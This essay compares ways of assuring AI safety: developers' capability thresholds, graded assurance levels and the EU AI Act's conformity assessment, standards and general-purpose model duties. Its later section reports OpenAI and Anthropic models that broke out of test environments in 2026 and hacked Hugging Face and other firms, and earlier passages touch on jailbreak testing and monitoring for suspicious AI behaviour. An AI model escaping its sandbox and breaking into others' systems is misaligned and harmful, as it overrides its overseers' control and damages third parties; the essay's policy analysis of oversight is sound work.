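At this threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, and test its models' alignment systematically. It also wants its own testers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached a version of this goal in October, for its filters on biological weapons. Anthropic set the goal, ran the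 comparison and judged that it had succeeded, though outsiders could have made at least that final judgement.

The policy also requires outside review of a risk report if the public version is heavily redacted and the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold. Since the November decision depended on future models, it isn't clear that any existing model counts. Anthropic could remove the doubt by treating its whole research programme as highly capable from the date of the announcement.

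### Strengths and weaknesses of each design

Companies can apply thresholds quickly. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to rating it, while METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. Thresholds also identify the type of danger. A hospital that learns a model is Critical in cybersecurity knows that it should fix its network, but it could not learn what the danger is from an assurance level such as "EAL4" or "AAL-2".

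The weakness is that each developer writes its own thresholds, decides when it has crossed them, and can change them. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In July it revised the automated-research threshold to exclude cases in which AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it enough that overall progress doesn't speed up. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect a self-reinforcing process. That makes sense, and the change did not prevent the company from declaring the threshold met four months later. But the change made the threshold harder to cross, and it was approved by the same company that would have to act if the threshold were crossed.

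Companies should be able to revise their criteria, since the Orange Book's unpopular mandatory controls showed the drawbacks of fixed ones. After each change, a company could report its results under both the old and the new wording for one or two reports, so that readers can see whether the revision altered a verdict.

Thresholds are also hard to compare across companies. Anthropic's four thresholds don't cover hacking, the capability that OpenAI first rated Critical. Anthropic has restricted access to models that are good at hacking, but it has no formal grade for them that a customer could compare with OpenAI's. Even where two companies cover the same danger, they use different definitions and tests.

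*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, identifies the lack of an assurance scale. It objects that the framework requires safeguards but doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that they work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The same objection applies to a promise to make a "strong argument", unless someone outside the company decides what is strong enough.

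Unlike a capability threshold, an assurance level (AAL) doesn't indicate how dangerous a company's models could be. A company could get the same level whether its best model could hack into hospitals or only recommend films, so a regulator who knew only the level couldn't tell which companies to audit first.

### Requiring more assurance at higher thresholds

The obvious solution is to let the capability threshold determine how much outside assurance a company needs, as the 1985 risk index did for computers. Anthropic's rule on outside review is a small step in this direction. The company also says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is adequate. Brundage and colleagues link their recommended levels to how close a company is to the frontier. Closeness to the frontier is easier to measure than danger,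 but using it could miss a specialised biology model from a company well behind in general ability.

The following scheme is invented, and uses the AALs for the depth of the audit.

| Highest level of danger that the developer can't rule out | Outside assurance required |
|---|---|
| Below any threshold | AAL-1, to check that the tests for dangerous abilities were sound |
| Significant but not critical | AAL-2 for the danger rating and the safeguards |
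| Critical | AAL-3 for both, including training and use inside the company |

The requirement should apply only to the relevant subject. A model that reaches the Critical threshold in hacking needs testers who can attack its misuse filters and its sandbox, and an expert on biological viruses would add little.

Such a scheme would give developers a new reason to conclude that a model is below the threshold, because crossing it would bring in expensive auditors with access to their secrets. The table's heading uses the word "can't" so that a developer who is unsure would have to accept the stricter requirement. Companies sometimes behave this way voluntarily. OpenAI disclosed its doubts about Astra in August, before it was certain, and Anthropic applied ASL-3 under similar uncertainty. The AAL-1 check at the bottom of the scale also matters, because without it nobody outside the company would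 examine the claim that exempts a model from the scheme's other requirements, namely that the model is harmless.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December two models had broken into the hardened network. An AAL-3 audit takes several years, so a company that hired auditors only once its model was Critical would release several more models before the audit was finished. The auditors would have to start when a model reaches a lower threshold, such as one of Google DeepMind's tracked levels, or when the company first expects a model to reach a higher one.

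Some companies' models will reach a critical capability threshold before auditors are ready to assess them. Those companies should then limit who can use the model, including among their own staff, until there is enough evidence that it is safe. This limit would also give them a reason to let auditors in early.

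## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act compared with assurance levels

Under the EU AI Act, whether an AI system must be checked before it goes on sale depends mainly on its intended use. The Act bans a few uses outright, lists others as high-risk and places few requirements on the rest. The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the legal requirements. The assessment has no levels, and the provider may not sell a system that doesn't meet the requirements.

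These duties have not started. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU law already regulated, such as medical devices and lifts. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current wording.

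### A hiring tool from design to sale

Suppose a company has built software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates.

1. The company classifies the tool. Selecting job candidates is on the list of high-risk uses. The Act exempts systems that do only a minor task, but never systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by how well they are likely to work is profiling. A provider that does claim the exemption has to write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database.
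2. It builds the tool to meet requirements on risk management, data, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The training data has to be representative enough of the people the tool will rank, for example, and a recruiter has to be able to overrule it.
3. It sets up a quality management system, which means written procedures for design, testing, data and later changes, with named people responsible.
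4. It writes technical documentation. This covers the design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, any models from other companies, and signed and dated test reports.
5. It carries out "internal control", the procedure in Annex VI of the Act. Its staff check that the quality management system complies, that the documentation shows the tool meets the requirements, and that they really developed the tool as documented.
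6. It signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility, adds the CE marking (a digital one, for online software) and registers the tool.
7. Once the tool is on sale, the company monitors it, reports serious incidents, and fixes or withdraws the tool if it stops complying.

Nobody outside the company has to examine the tool before it goes on sale. Afterwards, national authorities can demand the documentation and training data, and the source code if those aren't enough.

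### Which systems need a third party

The Act lists 25 high-risk uses in eight areas. Only three can require assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments. All three are in biometrics: identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive characteristics, and recognising their emotions. For the other 22, which include marking exams, pricing life insurance, dispatching ambulances and helping officials decide asylum claims, the provider does the assessment itself.

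Even a biometrics provider can choose internal control if it fully follows the official technical standards. Most of those standards don't exist yet, so for now it would need an outside check by a notified body. The standards should make the requirements clearer, but they will also make that check optional.

AI in regulated products gets more outside scrutiny, because it counts as high-risk only if the product already needed a third-party assessment. The notified body that examines a medical scanner will also have to check its AI.

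When a notified body does take part, under Annex VII, it examines the quality management system and the documentation, gets full access to the training and test data, and can require more tests or run its own. If these steps are not enough to establish whether the system conforms, it can also get access to the trained model and its parameters. It visits the company's premises and returns for periodic audits. As written, these rules allow an assessment about as deep as AAL-2, though of one product instead of a whole company.

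The provider chooses and pays the notified body, which encourages the shopping around that damaged the Common Criteria. The Act bars a provider from applying to two notified bodies at once and requires a body that refuses approval to tell the others, so a company can't hide a refusal from the next body it tries. Notified bodies also may not sell consultancy that would compromise their independence. A company can still start with the body that has the most lenient reputation, except when police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system. In that case the provider has no choice, because a public authority acts as the notified body.

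### What the CE marking tells a buyer

| | CE marking on a hiring tool | EAL4 certificate for a firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Who examined the product | The company that sells it | A licensed laboratory |
| Who set the requirements | The law, though the provider decides much of the detail | Often the vendor, sometimes a technical community |
| Depth of the examination | Not stated | EAL4 |
| Selling without it | Illegal in the EU, once the duties apply | Legal, unless a buyer or regulator demands it |

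Suppose one company tested its hiring tool for a week on old applications, while another paid outsiders to spend three months looking for discrimination. If both concluded that their tools complied, both tools have the same CE marking. A buyer can tell whether a notified body took part in the assessment, because its identification number would follow the marking, but hiring tools don't need a notified body.

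The buyer does learn some things that an EAL wouldn't reveal, because the instructions must state how accurate the tool was in tests and describe known circumstances in which it may do harm. The EU database will also include the declaration and, for most systems, the instructions. But its required entries don't include the general-purpose model a tool is built on, so a search might not reveal which tools use a flawed model. Regulators could find out from the technical documentation, one provider at a time.

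Like the 1985 risk index, the Act starts from the risk of a use, but it rarely requires more evidence for the riskier uses on its high-risk list. For example, software that places targeted job advertisements and software that dispatches ambulances go through the same internal control procedure.

### Harmonised standards and acceptable risk

The Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a number. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards cited in the EU's Official Journal, are meant to supply the detail. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write these standards. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the content of each standard before citing it.

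Work on the standards is late. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC announced that, as an "exceptional and temporary measure", they would skip the usual formal vote on any draft that got a positive response in consultation, publish it, and deal with the comments in the next version. This did not save the original timetable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, lists the delayed standards among the reasons that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. It also cites member states' delays in setting up their own arrangements for conformity assessment.

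By December 2026 the main standards had reached different stages:

- Quality management (EN 18286): this was the first standard published in support of the Act, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its use as a harmonised standard from 14 October.
- Risk management (prEN 18228): a draft went out for consultation in May 2026.
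- Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1): iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists a draft in consultation since May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027.

If the last of these standards is finished on time, providers will have about six months to apply it before the duties begin. The only finished standard covers a company's procedures, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, and not the quality of a product such as a hiring tool.

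CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The Act requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges it. Suppose two hiring tools both wrongly reject 5% of good applicants under 50 and 8% of those over 50. If one provider sets the largest acceptable gap at two percentage points and the other at four, the first tool fails and the second passes, although their error rates are the same.

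The draft's decision not to set a level is defensible, because no single number could suit both exam marking and ambulances, and the international standard for risk management of medical devices also leaves the level to the manufacturer. But a notified body examines most of the riskier medical devices and can ask the manufacturer to justify its choice, while nobody has to question a company about its hiring tool before the tool goes on sale. Separate standards for each use, with specific limits, would work more like Protection Profiles and make two hiring tools comparable.

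Such limits are partly political, so it matters who sits on the committee. A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the openness of the standards organisations and the range of experts involved.

### Certificates and substantial modifications

A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the uses on the Act's list and five for regulated products, and the body can extend it after a reassessment. The hiring tool has no such certificate and therefore no expiry date. With or without a certificate, a system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

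The definition suits lifts better than language models. Suppose the hiring tool runs on another company's model, and a new version comes out every ten weeks, or about 20 times in four years. Stating at the outset that the model will be replaced regularly would not be enough to avoid reassessment. The Act requires the provider to describe in detail the planned changes and how the system will stay compliant, which isn't possible for a model that doesn't exist yet.

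If the change is unplanned, the provider has to find out whether it affects compliance. In practice that means rerunning the tests for accuracy and discrimination, which is much of the work of a reassessment. A notified body that issued the certificate decides whether the change is substantial, while the hiring company makes that decision itself.

The transitional rule gives companies another reason to avoid changing their systems. The duties generally apply to systems on the market before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and be exempt for as long as it didn't change the design significantly, but systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. Customers who left Windows 2000 unpatched to preserve its certified configuration had a similar bad incentive.

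### Where Common Criteria certificates count

The EU does grade assurance in cybersecurity. Its Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines three levels:

- Basic: the product should withstand known, basic attacks. The evaluators at least review its documentation, and a scheme may let the manufacturer do this itself.
- Substantial: the product should withstand attackers with limited skills and resources. The evaluators check for publicly known flaws and test that the security features work.
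- High: the product should withstand skilled attackers with significant resources, and the evaluators try to break in.

EUCC, the first scheme under the EU Cybersecurity Act, applies the Common Criteria and offers only the upper two of the Act's three assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". The vulnerability analysis in EAL1 to EAL3 corresponds to "substantial", and the analysis in EAL4 and above corresponds to "high".

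Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirement if it has a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only as far as the certificate covers that requirement. A Common Criteria evaluation could therefore count towards the legal approval of an AI system.

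The link is narrow, however, because cybersecurity is only part of one of the Act's requirements. A certificate for the hiring tool's login and storage would not be evidence that it ranks people fairly. The Act's cybersecurity requirement also covers attacks specific to AI, such as planting bad examples in the training data or designing inputs that make the model err. An ordinary Common Criteria evaluation doesn't test for these, so the provider would have to show separately that its system resists them.

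The EU appears to have no cybersecurity certification scheme specifically for AI. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has studied how certification might apply to AI, but its work on further schemes has covered areas such as cloud services, 5G networks and digital identity wallets. A scheme for AI could reuse the three levels. At "high", for instance, evaluators might have to spend weeks trying to poison the training data or steal the weights.

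### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model needs no conformity assessment, even if it can break into well-defended networks. If a company builds a hiring tool on such a model, only the tool has to go through the assessment.

Developers must instead document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must also run evaluations that include adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

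Until a harmonised standard exists, developers can use the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Under its safety chapter, each company writes a safety framework, defines its own risk tiers and reports to the Commission's AI Office. The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, except in cases such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Like California's law, the code lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but in the EU a regulator can inspect what they did.

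Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

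These powers address one weakness of the voluntary audits in the United States, where companies can refuse auditors access. But the Commission doesn't have to evaluate every model, and models it hasn't examined aren't marked as such for buyers.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns the OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke out of test environments in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. In October the AI Office asked both companies for more information (Yicai, *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查*, 2026). On 6 December, Stanciuc wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that formal investigations could open that month.

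*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before release. If the models that escaped were unreleased and under test, the companies have a strong argument that the Act doesn't apply.

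The Commission has two possible replies. The weaker one is that the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and other companies' servers are part of the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't describe an accidental escape well. The stronger reply is that developers of models with systemic risk must reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of those models as well as their sale. That duty would mean little if it covered nothing before release. This reading is still hard to reconcile with the definition, and a court may have to decide.

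A separate exemption, for models made solely for scientific research, is much less likely to help a company that was developing a commercial product.

If the companies are right, the Act regulates the finished chatbot but not the stage when the worst known incidents happened. Lawmakers could fix this by starting the duties when a company first lets a powerful model act on the company's own computers. That would extend the law to work inside laboratories, which the exemption was meant to leave unregulated, so lawmakers should limit the change to models above a capability threshold.

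### Whether the EU should grade its assessments

The EU's design has advantages over a voluntary grade. Once the duties apply, a company must complete the assessment even if its customers don't ask for one, and foreign companies that sell in the EU must comply too. The Act also covers ordinary software that decides who gets a job or a loan, which frontier audits would not cover. Self-assessment keeps compliance affordable. A start-up with a hiring tool could hardly pay for an evaluation on the scale of EAL4, and smaller companies can use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

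The Act doesn't treat conformity as proof of safety. If a system complies but still endangers people's health or rights, the authorities can make the provider deal with the risk.

Self-assessment is weak because most outside checking happens only after someone has noticed harm. A lift failure is easy to notice, but a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and can't tell whether the tool also turned away most other applicants over 50. The Act gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision that affected them, but explaining one decision rarely reveals a pattern. Self-assessment is therefore least reliable for many of the high-risk uses the Act lists, because the victims can't compare their treatment with anyone else's.

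The Commission can change this without a new law, because the Act empowers it to require assessment by notified bodies for the other 22 uses after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough bodies. There won't be enough to cover all 22 uses at once, so the Commission should begin where mistakes are both grave and hard to detect, such as asylum decisions.

For the rest, a cheaper reform would be to add a few lines to each database entry stating who tested the system, for how long, and with what access. Buyers could then distinguish the week of tests on old applications from the three months of outside scrutiny. The company that paid for the outside scrutiny would also have a way to show buyers it had done so, which it now lacks.
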